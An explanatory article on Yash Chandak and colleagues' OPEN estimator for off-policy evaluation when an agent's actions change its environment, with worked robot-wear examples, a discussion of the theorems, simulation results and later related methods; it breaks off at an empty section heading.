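# Yash Chandak on off-policy evaluation when actions change the environment

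## The problem: judging a new policy from old data when actions change the environment

Off-policy evaluation predicts how well a new decision rule would perform, using only records of what an older rule did. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make sequences of decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where the older rule's actions have been changing the environment, as when a recommender system shifts its users' tastes. The paper introduces an estimator named OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains), which infers from the logs how the new rule's performance would have changed over time and projects that pattern forward. The method assumes that the way performance changes stays fixed even as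 the environment changes.

### Scoring a policy from someone else's logs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. In an automated insulin system, the observation might be a glucose reading and the size of the next meal, and the action is a dose. An episode is a bounded period of interaction, such as a day or a session, and its return is the sum of the rewards observed in it. Because returns vary by chance, a policy is judged by its performance, J, which is its expected return in a given episode's environment.

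The direct way to learn a policy's performance is to run it, but a bad policy for choosing insulin doses could hurt someone before anyone had measured how bad it was. Off-policy evaluation instead uses logged data to predict the performance of a new policy, called the evaluation policy, π. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, β.

The standard tool is importance sampling. For each step of a logged episode, it divides the probability that π gives to the logged action by the probability that β gave it. The product of these fractions over the whole episode is the importance ratio, ρ. Multiplying the logged return by ρ gives an estimate of what π would have earned in that episode. Episodes that are more likely under π than under β therefore count for more.

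A robot chooses once a day between walking, for a reward of 8, and running, for a reward of 10. For now, we assume that nothing wears out. The behaviour policy walks with probability 0.8 and runs with probability 0.2, while the evaluation policy walks with probability 0.2 and runs with probability 0.8. A logged running day has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it yields an estimate of 4 × 10 = 40. A logged walking day has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and yields an estimate of 0.25 × 8 = 2. Running days make up a fifth of the log, so the estimates average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6. This equals the evaluation policy's average reward, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.

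So the method is right on average, provided that β gave some probability to every action π might take. But the individual estimates, 40 and 2, are far from the true value of 9.6. Longer episodes make this much worse because the ratios multiply, and ten steps with a ratio of 4 at each give a weight above a million. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of episodes. This adds some bias but makes the estimates much steadier.

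### Why the standard methods need a reset or a steady state

Averaging over the log worked for the robot because every day was a new sample from the same environment. Conventional off-policy evaluation gets such repeated samples in one of two ways. In the episodic setting, the environment resets, and each episode starts from the same distribution of starting states and follows the same rules, so a thousand episodes are a thousand samples of the same process. In the continuing setting, there is no reset, but the process is ergodic, which means roughly that it can always return to any state. Such a process settles into a steady state, so one long run supplies the repeated samples.

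Chandak and colleagues point out that public health has only one history, which nobody can rerun, and that it has not settled into a steady state. The user base of a large platform is much the same. The company can restore last year's software, but it can't return users to the habits they had before a year of recommendations.

The same difficulty arises in treating a single patient. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, Chandak (2022) discusses the management of type 1 diabetes. Earlier researchers had treated each day as an independent episode, although a patient's morning blood glucose depends on the previous day's insulin. The patient also ages, so there is no steady state to wait for.

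A changing environment can also be described as a larger one whose rules never change. Age, insulin sensitivity and everything else that drifts become part of a hidden state, and all the episodes are chained into one long episode. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only observations and the next state depends on the current state and action. Chandak and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but the new description adds no data, and there is still only one episode to learn from. Chandak adds that even knowing the hidden state would not be enough, since the starting states would still drift and the process still could not revisit its past. The patient's hidden state may also reach values that appear nowhere in the log.

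### Passive, active and hybrid change

An environment whose rules change is called non-stationary, and what we can learn from a log depends on what causes the change. Chandak and colleagues take their classification from a 2020 survey of continual reinforcement learning by Khetarpal, Riemer, Rish and Precup. Non-stationarity is passive if the change does not depend on the agent's actions, active if the agent's past actions cause it, and hybrid if both kinds of change occur at once.

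Actions also change the state of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the change is active because the effects of actions last beyond the end of the episode. Mᵢ denotes the environment in episode i, and Hᵢ denotes the record of what happened in it. The next environment, Mᵢ₊₁, is drawn from a probability distribution that may depend on both. The change from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ has an active part if that distribution depends on Hᵢ, and is passive otherwise.

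Most of the authors' examples are hybrid:

- **Health care.** Hospitals and other infrastructure change over the decades for their own reasons, while the health of the population also evolves with the treatments that past policies made available.
- **Online education and product recommendation.** The mix of users drifts, and their preferences also change through contact with the system. Seasonal swings in what shoppers want are a purely passive case.
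- **Social media.** Users' partisan bias responds to political events, and also to the self-validation that comes from posts and advertisements the recommender has already shown them.

The thesis also describes a driver-assistance system whose warnings the driver learns to ignore because of false alarms, an example I find easier to picture than any of these.

These examples motivate the problem, but neither they nor the classification shows how much of the change in a platform's users is active, which is an empirical question.

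### The robot that wears out its motors

To show what goes wrong when a method ignores active change, Chandak and colleagues add wear back to the robot example. Walking still earns 8 and running 10, but each run wears the motors, which lowers the next day's return by a small factor whether the robot walks or runs. The paper doesn't specify this factor, so the illustration here assumes that each run cuts all future rewards by 2%.

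A robot that always runs earns 10 on the first day, 9.80 on the second, 9.60 on the third, and so on. A robot that always walks earns 8 every day.

| Days elapsed | Total reward, always running | Total reward, always walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 107.6 | 96 |
| 24 | 192.1 | 192 |
| 25 | 198.3 | 200 |
| 100 | 433.7 | 800 |
| 200 | 491.2 | 1,600 |

The runner's total reward is higher than the walker's for the first 24 days and lower from day 25 on. After 200 days, the runner has earned about 491 and the walker 1,600. The runner's total could never pass 500, however long it continued.

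Running earns a higher reward than walking every day, even as the robot wears down. After twelve runs, a day of running earns about 7.85, which is less than a fresh robot earns by walking, but walking would now earn this robot only 6.28. Wear scales both rewards equally, so running always earns a quarter more than walking, and anyone comparing the two options each morning would choose to run. Seeing how much running lowers later rewards requires comparing two histories, and the log contains just one.

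### Earlier methods in Chandak's doctoral work

The paper grew out of Chandak's doctoral research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Philip Thomas, who is also its last author. The thesis, dated May 2022, covers OPEN in its final technical chapter. The paper lists Chandak, Thomas, Shiv Shankar and Bruno Castro da Silva as affiliated with the University of Massachusetts. Nathaniel Bastian was at the United States Military Academy and Emma Brunskill was at Stanford. Chandak later took a postdoctoral post with Brunskill at Stanford, according to Chandak's web page.

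Two earlier methods in the thesis deal with passive change. The first, Prognosticator, uses importance sampling to estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode. It then fits a curve to these estimates against episode number and extends the curve into the future. Because the forecast varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, the method can also search for the policy with the best forecast. Chandak notes that this search sometimes favours a policy for having done badly in the distant past, since a rise from a low start leads to a higher forecast.

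The second method, SPIN, adds confidence intervals for settings where replacing a working policy is risky. It starts from a policy already known to be safe and splits the log in two, using one part to find a promising candidate and the other to test it. SPIN adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the safe policy. To get an interval from a single history, SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of the errors around the fitted curve to produce many artificial histories. In Chandak's simulations, existing safety methods that ignored non-stationarity produced up to five times more unsafe behaviour than the user had specified.

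Both methods have to assume that the change is passive. The curve's only input is time, so it cannot represent the effect of actions.

For the robot, the estimated curves for running and walking decline together in any log, and running stays a quarter higher at every horizon when the curves are extended. The method therefore recommends running, which wears the motors further. The next round of data shows a steeper decline, but the method again attributes it to outside causes, so it never recommends walking.

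The same problem affects the evaluation of a single policy. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy runs on a fifth of days and the evaluation policy runs on four fifths. The robot's rewards shrink by an average of 0.4% a day under the behaviour policy, but would shrink by 1.6% a day under the evaluation policy. Extending the logged trend would therefore predict that the evaluation policy keeps about 67% of its initial performance after 100 days, when the true figure is about 20%. More data would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the decline under the behaviour policy.

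### The formal task

The data consist of n logged episodes, H₁ to Hₙ, together with the probabilities that the behaviour policies gave to the logged actions. The behaviour policy may differ from one episode to the next. Given these data, the task is to estimate the total performance of π if it ran for the next L episodes:

𝒥(π) = E[ Jₙ₊₁(π) + Jₙ₊₂(π) + … (L terms in all) | H₁, …, Hₙ ],

where the expectation assumes that π chooses all the actions from episode n+1 onwards.

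That last condition distinguishes this problem from ordinary forecasting. The second term depends on what π does to the environment in the first of the new episodes, the third on what it does in the first two, and so on. The choice of L can also change which policy is better. For a fresh robot with the 2% loss, always running is better if L is 20, but always walking is better if L is 200. Even a perfectly accurate evaluation over a short horizon could therefore lead someone to choose the policy that ruins the motors.

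In the on-policy case, where β and π are the same policy, part of the difficulty disappears because the wear recorded in the log is the wear that π causes. Even then, the average of past returns is a poor estimate of future performance, because future episodes will differ from those in the log. The off-policy case, which is the paper's main concern, requires estimating both how π would have performed in past environments and how those environments would have changed if π had acted in them.

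No method can judge a new policy from old data if the environment can change in any way, since the next episode might have nothing to do with the previous ones. Chandak and colleagues therefore need some regularity that carries over from the past to the future, and they look for it in the sequence of performances instead of in the environment. This means they don't have to model a patient or an electorate, but a policy's past performance must carry enough information about what comes next.

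## The theory: how the estimator works and what its proofs require

### The assumption about how performance changes

The regularity that Chandak and colleagues rely on is their Assumption 1. It involves the evaluation policy, π, and whichever policy acts during episode i, written π′, which may or may not be π. For every environment m in which π's performance is j,

Pr( Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Mᵢ = m; π′ ) = Pr( Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Jᵢ(π) = j; π′ ),

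and this holds for every next performance y, every pair of policies and every episode. On the left is the prediction of someone who knows everything about the current environment. On the right is the prediction of someone who knows only how well π performs in it. If the two are always equal, then π's current performance is enough to predict the distribution of its next performance, whichever policy acts in between.

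This combines two conditions. The rule that links one performance to the next must be the same in every episode, which Chandak and his coauthors call higher-order stationarity. Performance must also be an adequate summary of the environment. The robot from the previous section meets both conditions. The evaluation policy earns 9.6 a day on average when the robot is new and proportionally less as it wears, so the wear can be calculated exactly from its performance, and a run causes a 2% loss on day 500 just as it did on day 5. Two special cases are a stationary environment, in which the next performance always equals the current one, and passive change, in which the choice of π′ makes no difference.

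The second condition is more demanding. If π performs equally well in two environments, its future performance must follow the same distribution from either one, even if the reasons for its current performance differ. For example, if users click on a recommender's suggestions out of interest in March and just as often out of habit in June, their future clicking must follow the same distribution from either month.

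### Why the assumption concerns performance

In the version of the assumption in Chandak's thesis, the fixed rule can apply to the whole environment, to a hidden parameter or to a policy's performance. This version therefore allows for structure in the hidden state, such as the friction in a motor or the interests of a user, which may seem more natural to assume.

Chandak and colleagues give several reasons for forecasting performance directly instead of forecasting the hidden variable that affects it. Even in a stationary environment, logged observations are often not enough to infer a hidden variable without further assumptions. Predicting performance from a forecast of the hidden variable would also require knowing how performance depends on that variable, including at values that never occurred in the log. They argue that a single assumption about performance can often replace separate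 assumptions about how the hidden variable moves and how it affects performance. For example, if the hidden variable changes smoothly and performance depends smoothly on it, then performance changes smoothly too. Performance is also a single number, while the hidden variable may have many dimensions.

But performance can be harder to predict than the hidden variable behind it, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose that a hidden variable goes up by 1 in each episode and that performance is its sine. The hidden variable is easy to predict from its last value, but a performance of 0.5 is not enough to predict the next one, because the wave could be rising or falling. Two past performances are enough, since sin(i+1) = 2cos(1)·sin(i) − sin(i−1). A relaxed version of the assumption therefore lets the prediction use several past performances.

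Their other examples show when past performance can and can't predict future performance. If a user's interests drift smoothly, past performances often indicate where performance is heading. Sudden jumps are also acceptable if they follow a pattern. For instance, a policy whose performance alternates between 10 and 6 satisfies Jᵢ₊₁ = 16 − Jᵢ exactly. The assumption fails for an industrial motor that wears without affecting performance until it breaks. More past values don't help, because a new motor and one that is about to fail can have the same flat record.

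Chandak and colleagues ask practitioners to check whether the assumption holds at least approximately in their own setting. For the motor, practitioners can't tell this from the performance record, so they would have to use knowledge of how such motors fail.

### Correcting for the logged actions twice

OPEN begins by estimating how π would have performed in each past episode. It can use the importance ratio described earlier, or a less noisy variant called per-decision importance sampling. The variant multiplies each reward by the ratio for the actions up to that step only, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward:

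Ĵᵢ(π) = ρᵢ¹Rᵢ¹ + ρᵢ²Rᵢ² + … + ρᵢᵀRᵢᵀ,

where Rᵢᵗ is the reward at step t of episode i, ρᵢᵗ is the ratio for the first t actions, and T is the number of steps. The robot acts once per episode, so the two methods agree.

Assumption 2 makes precise the earlier condition that the behaviour policy, β, must sometimes take every action that π might take. It requires that the probability of any action under π, divided by its probability under β, never exceed a fixed bound. Ĵᵢ(π) is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

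Because β collected the log, regressing each estimate on the one before it (autoregression) would recover the decline that β causes. Prognosticator and SPIN make the same error. Autoregression would be the next step if π had collected the log.

What OPEN needs to know is how well π would have performed in episode i+1 if π had also acted in episode i. Theorem 1 gives the answer by applying the importance ratio a second time:

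E_π[ Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j ] = E_β[ ρᵢ · Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ = m ].

The proof splits the probability of two successive episodes into three factors:

1. the probability of the actions and observations in episode i, which depends on the policy;
2. the probability of the next environment, given the current environment and what happened in it;
3. the probability of the actions and observations in episode i+1, which again depends on the policy.

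Given the events of episode i, the probability of the next environment is the same whether β or π produced them. Replacing β with π therefore changes only the probabilities of what happens within episodes i and i+1. The ratio ρᵢ corrects for this change in episode i, and the ratio inside Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) corrects for it in episode i+1. Assumption 1 then allows the prediction to depend on π's performance instead of the whole environment.

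The correction is easy to follow for a new robot, with β running on 20% of days and π on 80%:

| Logged action in episode i | Probability under β | ρᵢ | π's performance in episode i+1 | That performance × ρᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.2 | 4 | 9.408 | 37.632 |
| Walk | 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.600 | 2.400 |
| Average under β | | | 9.562 | 9.446 |

Without ρᵢ, π's performance appears to fall from 9.6 to 9.562, a decay factor of 0.996, which is the rate at which β wears out the robot. With ρᵢ, the next performance is 9.446 and the factor is 0.984, the true rate under π. After 200 episodes, a factor of 0.996 would leave about 45% of the initial performance, while 0.984 would leave about 4%.

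OPEN can work with a single history because this step treats each pair of neighbouring episodes as a small trial of what running or walking does to the robot. Under Assumption 1, the same rule applies to every pair, so a log of n episodes contains n − 1 trials. These trials replace the repeated samples that conventional methods get from resets or a steady state.

One ratio is enough only if the next environment depends solely on the current environment and what happened in the current episode. If it also depends directly on what happened in earlier episodes, the method needs a ratio for each of those episodes, and the estimates become noisier. If the change is known to be passive, ρᵢ only adds noise. In the on-policy case, every ratio equals 1, so the correction has no effect.

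### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong slope

Suppose π's expected next performance is θ times its current performance. For the robot, θ is 0.984. Least squares could estimate θ by finding the slope that best predicts the targets, ρᵢĴᵢ₊₁(π), from the inputs, Jᵢ(π). However, the log provides only noisy estimates of these inputs, Ĵᵢ(π).

Noise in the targets averages out as the log grows, but noise in the inputs does not. Chandak and colleagues show that the naive estimate converges to

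θ × S / (S + V),

where S is the average squared performance and V is the average variance of the noise in the inputs. The result is not θ unless the inputs are free of noise. To take a general illustration, if S is 80 and V is 320, a true slope of 0.984 becomes 0.984 × 80/400, or about 0.197. The forecast would then have π lose four fifths of its performance in a single episode, and a longer log would not correct it. With so much noise, a high input is mostly luck. If the target does not share that luck, the best-fitting line is nearly flat.

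The formula depends on that last condition, which OPEN's inputs and targets do not meet. Chandak and colleagues treat the noise in the input as uncorrelated with the noise in the target, although both contain ρᵢ. A logged run has a ratio of 4, so it raises the robot's input and target together. The naive slope for the robot is therefore about 0.943, rather than the 0.281 the formula gives. The bias is much smaller than the formula implies, but it compounds over a long horizon. After 200 episodes, a factor of 0.943 would leave about 0.001% of the initial performance, when the true figure is 4%.

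### Using the previous estimate as an instrument

Economists often handle noisy inputs with an instrumental variable, a quantity correlated with the input but not with its noise. OPEN's basic version uses the previous episode's estimate, Ĵᵢ₋₁(π), as the instrument for Ĵᵢ(π).

It's not obvious that this is allowed, because the two estimates are not independent. If the robot ran yesterday, today's estimate will be either 39.2 or 1.96, while if it walked, the estimate will be 40 or 2. Yesterday's action therefore affects the size of today's error. But the average error is zero in both cases, since the estimates average 9.408 after a run and 9.6 after a walk, which are the true performances. Theorem 2 establishes this in general:

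Cov( Ĵᵢ₋₁(π), Ĵᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π) ) = 0.

The instrument must also be correlated with the input, so Assumption 3 is that the covariance of Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) and Ĵᵢ(π) is not zero. The authors expect this to hold if performance does not change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

The regression then has two stages. The first predicts each Ĵᵢ(π) from Ĵᵢ₋₁(π), which gives a smoothed input. The second predicts ρᵢĴᵢ₊₁(π) from the smoothed input. If both relationships are straight lines through the origin, the two stages reduce to one formula:

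θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) · ρᵢ · Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) · Ĵᵢ(π),

with both sums running from i = 2 to n − 1.

The denominator removes the bias. In the naive regression, the denominator is the sum of the squares of Ĵᵢ(π), and squaring makes errors of either sign count as positive amounts. Here it is a sum of products of two different estimates, and by Theorem 2 the error in the later estimate averages out. For a robot that is new in episode i − 1, the average term is 89.17 in the numerator and 90.62 in the denominator, a ratio of 0.984.

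The drawback is higher variance. If successive estimates are only weakly related, the denominator can be close to zero, and small errors in it produce large swings in θ̂. Importance sampling makes this more likely, because the noise in each estimate can hide the connection between one performance and the next.

State-space methods such as the Kalman filter also track a changing quantity through noisy measurements, but they would need a model of the noise, which OPEN does not. Chandak and colleagues note that such a model would be hard to build here because the amount of noise varies with the policy that collected each episode.

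### Reducing the variance and making the forecast

The targets are also very noisy, since each one contains the ratios from two episodes. If a new robot runs on two successive days, the product of the ratios is 16. The second day's return is 9.8, so the target is 16 × 9.8 = 156.8, although the quantity it estimates is about 9.4.

The final version of OPEN applies the ratios to the squared errors instead of the targets, adapting a method that Mahmood, van Hasselt and Sutton published in 2014 for stationary problems. Let Gᵢ be the return that β actually earned in episode i. For straight lines through the origin, the two stages are:

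1. choose φ to minimise Σ ρᵢ · ( φ·Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) − Gᵢ )²;
2. choose θ to minimise Σ ρᵢρᵢ₊₁ · ( θ·φ·Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) − Gᵢ₊₁ )².

The two successive runs now contribute an ordinary target of 9.8 with a weight of 16. Chandak and colleagues also divide the weights in each stage by their sum, which keeps them between 0 and 1. This division does not change the fitted slopes, so any reduction in variance must come from using the ratios as weights instead of multiplying the targets by them.

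OPEN applies the fitted rule to its latest smoothed estimate to predict performance in the next episode, then to that prediction, and so on for L episodes. It adds up these predictions to estimate 𝒥(π), the total performance over those episodes. If π's performance in the first new episode is 9.6, a factor of 0.984 gives a total of about 576 over 200 episodes, while the uncorrected factor of 0.996 gives about 1,323.

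Repeating the rule also compounds any error in θ. If the estimate were 0.02 too high, at 1.004, the forecast would show the robot's performance more than doubling over 200 episodes, when it should fall by 96%.

### What the consistency theorems cover

By Theorem 3, the two-stage estimator is strongly consistent, meaning that θ̂ converges to the true θ with probability one as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Theorem 4 extends this to the weighted version. Both theorems require Assumptions 1 to 3, linear relationships, and a prediction based on one past performance. The log must also record the probabilities that the behaviour policies gave to their actions, because the ratios can't be calculated exactly without them. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence or a confidence interval.

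The restriction to one past performance matters because the simulations use hundreds. If the target depends on two past performances, Ĵᵢ₋₁(π) cannot be the only instrument, because the performance it estimates then affects the target directly. Chandak and colleagues suggest adding an older estimate as another instrument but leave the proof to future work.

Assumption 3 also does not guarantee a condition the proof needs. The proof divides by the average of Ĵᵢ₋₁(π)·Ĵᵢ(π) over the log, so this average must stay away from zero as the log grows. Assumption 3 concerns the covariance of each pair of estimates, and a nonzero covariance for every pair does not prevent the average product from shrinking towards zero.

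This happens to the robot, whose performance decays towards nothing under β, so late episodes add almost nothing to either sum in the formula for θ̂. If each episode counts in proportion to the square of the robot's remaining performance, an endless log holds only as much information as about 126 episodes from a new robot. The numerator and denominator still have the right ratio on average, but their noise never averages out. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the unweighted θ̂ is about 0.3 however long the log becomes, while the difference between β's decay factor and π's is only 0.012. The theorem can still apply where performance keeps fluctuating instead of dying away, because new episodes keep adding information.

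## The simulations, and the estimators that followed

### The four simulated environments

The consistency theorems describe what happens as a log grows without limit. To see how OPEN does on a log of 2,000 episodes, Chandak and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. In each, the behaviour policy, β, produced the log, and OPEN predicted how the evaluation policy, π, would perform over the next 200 episodes.

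The researchers could check such a prediction in simulation. After collecting each log, they copied the environment as it stood, ran π in the copies through 30 possible futures and took the average as the true answer. They repeated the test at several speeds of change, where zero means the environment stays the same, and ran 30 trials of each method at each speed.

| Environment | What changes between episodes | Kind of change |
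|---|---|---|
| Robot | Running wears the motors and lowers all later rewards | Active |
| Mountain car | The engine loses force in proportion to the car's average speed in the previous episode | Active |
| Type 1 diabetes | The patient's insulin sensitivity and other traits swing between two settings | Passive |
| Air ambulances | Urgent calls become more and less frequent, and ambulances slow down with use | Hybrid |

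The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The diabetes environment is an open-source version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It simulates a patient minute by minute, so a day has 1,440 steps. Its equations are nonlinear, so nobody knows in advance how a policy's performance will change over time. Chandak and colleagues consider this setting closer to real life, where Assumption 1 may hold only roughly.

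In the air-ambulance environment, four ambulances serve 34 zones of a conflict region, and calls have three priority levels. The policy decides whether to answer each call and which ambulance to send. An ambulance that is already out can't respond if a more urgent call comes in.

The researchers compared OPEN with three other methods. Weighted importance sampling uses the whole log as if nothing had changed, and its sliding-window form uses only the last 400 episodes. The third was Prognosticator, Chandak's earlier method for passive change.

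### What the simulations found

Once the environment changed, OPEN usually had the lowest bias, meaning that its average prediction over the 30 trials was closest to the truth. The bias of weighted importance sampling grew with the speed of change. Prognosticator followed the trend better than weighted importance sampling, but not as well as OPEN.

Chandak and colleagues also show a single run with the robot in detail. Because β mostly walked, π's performance fell slowly over the 2,000 logged episodes. OPEN correctly predicted that it would fall faster once π took over and ran more often. (The simulated wear must have been much gentler than the 2% per run assumed in the earlier illustrations, which would have left almost nothing by the end of the log.)

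When the environment didn't change, weighted importance sampling was generally the better choice, and on the robot OPEN did worse than both weighted importance sampling and Prognosticator. OPEN did best on the unchanging mountain car, but Chandak attributes this to weighted importance sampling's large bias on finite logs, a quirk of that environment.

For a hospital with only one log, mean squared error is more informative than bias because it also counts how much the predictions vary from log to log. OPEN had the lowest squared error on the robot and did well on the mountain car. With the air ambulances, it did well at speeds of 0 and 1. At a speed of 2 it still had the lowest bias, but its squared error was relatively high. Someone with a single log from that environment might have been better off with a method whose predictions varied less, even if it was more biased.

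OPEN also beat Prognosticator when the change was purely passive, the case Prognosticator was designed for. It did so at every speed of change above zero, both with the diabetes patient and with a version of the robot whose rewards fluctuated by themselves. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the curve Prognosticator fits, which is a sum of waves. With too few waves, the curve can't follow the trend, and with too many, it fits the noise and extrapolates poorly. OPEN predicts each performance from earlier ones, which proved more reliable.

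I think OPEN's advantage under passive change makes the results for active change harder to interpret. OPEN differs from Prognosticator in how it forecasts and in its second correction for the logged actions. That correction is useless under passive change, so OPEN's advantage there must come from the rest of the method, and some of its advantage under active change may too. The researchers varied the number of past episodes that OPEN uses and the number of waves in Prognosticator's curve. They don't report a version of OPEN without the second correction, so the plots can't show how much that correction contributes.

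### Limits of the tests

All of the active change in these simulations was mechanical wear. Motors, engines and ambulances deteriorate gradually and in one direction, and the damage soon affects performance. People can also learn, get bored, recover or leave, but no environment included a user whose preferences or knowledge changed in response to the policy. The diabetes patient's body changed on a schedule that the insulin doses could not affect.

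The logs were also unusually favourable. Outside the robot environment, β was an equal mixture of π and random choice, so it gave every action at least half the probability that π gave it. β could therefore take any action that π could, and the importance ratio for a single step could never exceed 2, although the ratios could still multiply to large values over an episode. A clinic would not choose half of its treatments at random, and a new policy may differ much more from the old one.

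The version of OPEN in the simulations was not the one that the theorems cover. Chandak and colleagues found that the previous episode's estimate, Ĵᵢ₋₁(π), was too noisy to be a good instrument. They replaced it with two quantities from each past episode:

- the return that β actually earned, which often rises and falls with π's performance (or moves in the opposite direction);
- a steadier estimate of π's performance, which divides the usual one by the average importance ratio up to that episode.

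They also used hundreds of past episodes for each prediction, where the theorems allow one. The appendix gives the number as 400 in one place and 300 in another. If it was 400 and both stages were linear, the first stage had to fit 800 coefficients to 1,600 episodes, and the second had to fit 400 coefficients to 1,200. With that many coefficients, both stages could easily fit noise, and the researchers found it important to stop the fitting early. The theorems assume that the fitting runs to completion, so only the simulations provide evidence for this version.

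A practitioner would also have to choose the number of past episodes without knowing the true future, whereas the researchers could compare settings by their bias. But they found that OPEN was less sensitive to this choice than Prognosticator was to the number of waves.

OPEN's most serious practical limitation is that it gives a single number with no confidence interval. A forecast that a new insulin policy will do slightly better than the old one is of little use if the error could be ten times the difference. Chandak and colleagues write that using OPEN in its current form in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". They describe a hard choice between methods that give intervals but assume an unchanging environment, and OPEN, which allows for change but gives no interval. SPIN, from Chandak's earlier work, provides intervals under passive change only.

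### Two later estimators

In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) do provide confidence intervals, but for an easier question. They estimate how well a policy would perform now, given plenty of old data and a small amount of new data. They assume that rewards change only at known times, such as the end of each week.

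Their method uses the old data to train a model that predicts the reward for each action. It then corrects the model with the new data, weighting each prediction error by its importance ratio. For example, if the model predicts that π will earn 9 and the weighted errors average −0.5, the corrected estimate is 8.5. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Liu and colleagues reduce the noise further by refitting the model's predictions to the new data, which adds a small bias that disappears as the new data accumulate.

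One of their tests used film ratings from about 2,000 active users of the MovieLens website, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but intervals from sliding-window methods did not, even when the window included just one earlier period.

The ratings in this test were fixed in advance, so the policy's recommendations could not affect them. But the estimate of current performance doesn't depend on what caused past changes, so it could still be valid after active change if rewards stay constant while the new data are collected. It would describe how π performs in the environment that β has produced, but not how π would then change it. To predict later periods, Liu and colleagues fit a curve over time, as Prognosticator does, and this also leaves out the effect of actions.

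In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) forecast future performance from calendar patterns. To predict how a policy will do on a Saturday next month, their estimator, OPFV, reweights the Saturday records in the log for the new policy's actions. A fitted reward model accounts for effects that the day of the week does not explain. Narrower calendar categories reduce bias but leave fewer matching records, so the researchers use the data to choose between categories.

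OPFV lets rewards depend on the date, the user and the current action, but not on earlier actions. If a new policy would tire its viewers by September, data logged on Saturdays under the old policy would not show it. In an appendix, Shimizu and colleagues argue that OPEN shares Prognosticator's weaknesses because it also estimates past performance and then extrapolates. However, their experiments compare OPFV only with Prognosticator and with methods for unchanging environments, so this criticism of OPEN remains untested.

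In synthetic data with eight repeating seasons, OPFV was the most accurate method when the seasons strongly affected rewards, and about as good as the others when the effect was weak. The main test on real data involved learning a new policy rather than evaluating a given one. Shimizu and colleagues trained policies on a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou and scored them on the following month, using the time users spent watching a recommended video divided by the video's length.

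OPFV's best version averaged 1.67 over ten runs, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for the best of the other methods. The standard deviations ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, so ten runs are too few to be confident in this ranking. The scores were themselves off-policy estimates, because Shimizu and colleagues never ran the learned policies on the app.

### Performative reinforcement learning

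Another line of research, performative reinforcement learning, studies environments whose rewards and rules depend on the deployed policy. Mandal and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues let the environment also depend on its own previous state. This brings the framework close to OPEN's setting, because it can model users who adapt gradually to a new recommender.

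Rank and colleagues look for a stable policy, one that is the best choice in the environment it produces. They deploy a policy, collect data while the environment responds, train the best policy for the new environment, then deploy that one and repeat the process. They prove that this process converges under certain conditions, including that the environment would eventually settle if the policy stayed the same. In their simulations, a version that combined data from several deployments converged fastest.

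But a stable policy can be a bad one. Suppose the robot gets some maintenance every night, so its wear levels off, and a robot that always runs ends up at half its original performance. It then earns 5 a day by running and would earn 4 by walking, so retraining keeps it running. A robot that always walks earns 8 a day but would earn 10 by running, so retraining would switch it to running. Of these two policies, only always running is stable, even though always walking earns more over time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies, and aims instead for the policy that earns the most in the environment it produces.

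Most of this research assumes that deployments are the only cause of change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds outside drift, which makes the change hybrid, but it covers predictive models, not sequences of decisions. The best model then changes over time, so the paper evaluates a learner against a series of best models instead of a single one.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, measured how often a test that misses the environment's response picks the wrong update to an agent. They used Melting Pot, a collection of games for several agents, and two simplified forms of poker. In 51 of 90 cases, none of the updates that scored best on this test was among the best after deployment.

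The length of the response made a large difference. In another poker experiment, 2.5% of the apparent improvements were harmful when the response lasted one step, compared with 51.7% when it lasted eight. These rates come from games in which the other players adapt, so they can't be applied to patients or viewers, but they suggest that a short trial of a new policy could miss most of the harm.

Wang and colleagues propose reserving resource-intensive, realistic tests for the updates where the result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulator, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method and 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. Their method requires running the new policy in an environment that reacts to it, while OPEN needs only the old log.

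## Evidence from systems that influence their users

Chandak and colleagues conclude that OPEN could help practitioners identify policies that may be "actively causing harm or damage", and that later work could extend it to controlling a changing process. OPEN is suited to harm like the robot's wear, where a policy's actions lower its own later rewards, but its forecast does not account for harm that does not affect the reward.

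Chandak treats control as an open problem. Since an agent's actions affect how its environment changes, a method could in principle steer the change towards better performance, but he leaves doing so safely and reliably to future work. Steering the change means protecting the motors if the agent is a robot, but influencing what people know and want if it is a tutor or a recommender. He also doubts the usual strategy of exploring first and then using what was learned, because what the agent learned early may no longer hold once the environment has changed.

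### Setting up OPEN for a tutor or a recommender

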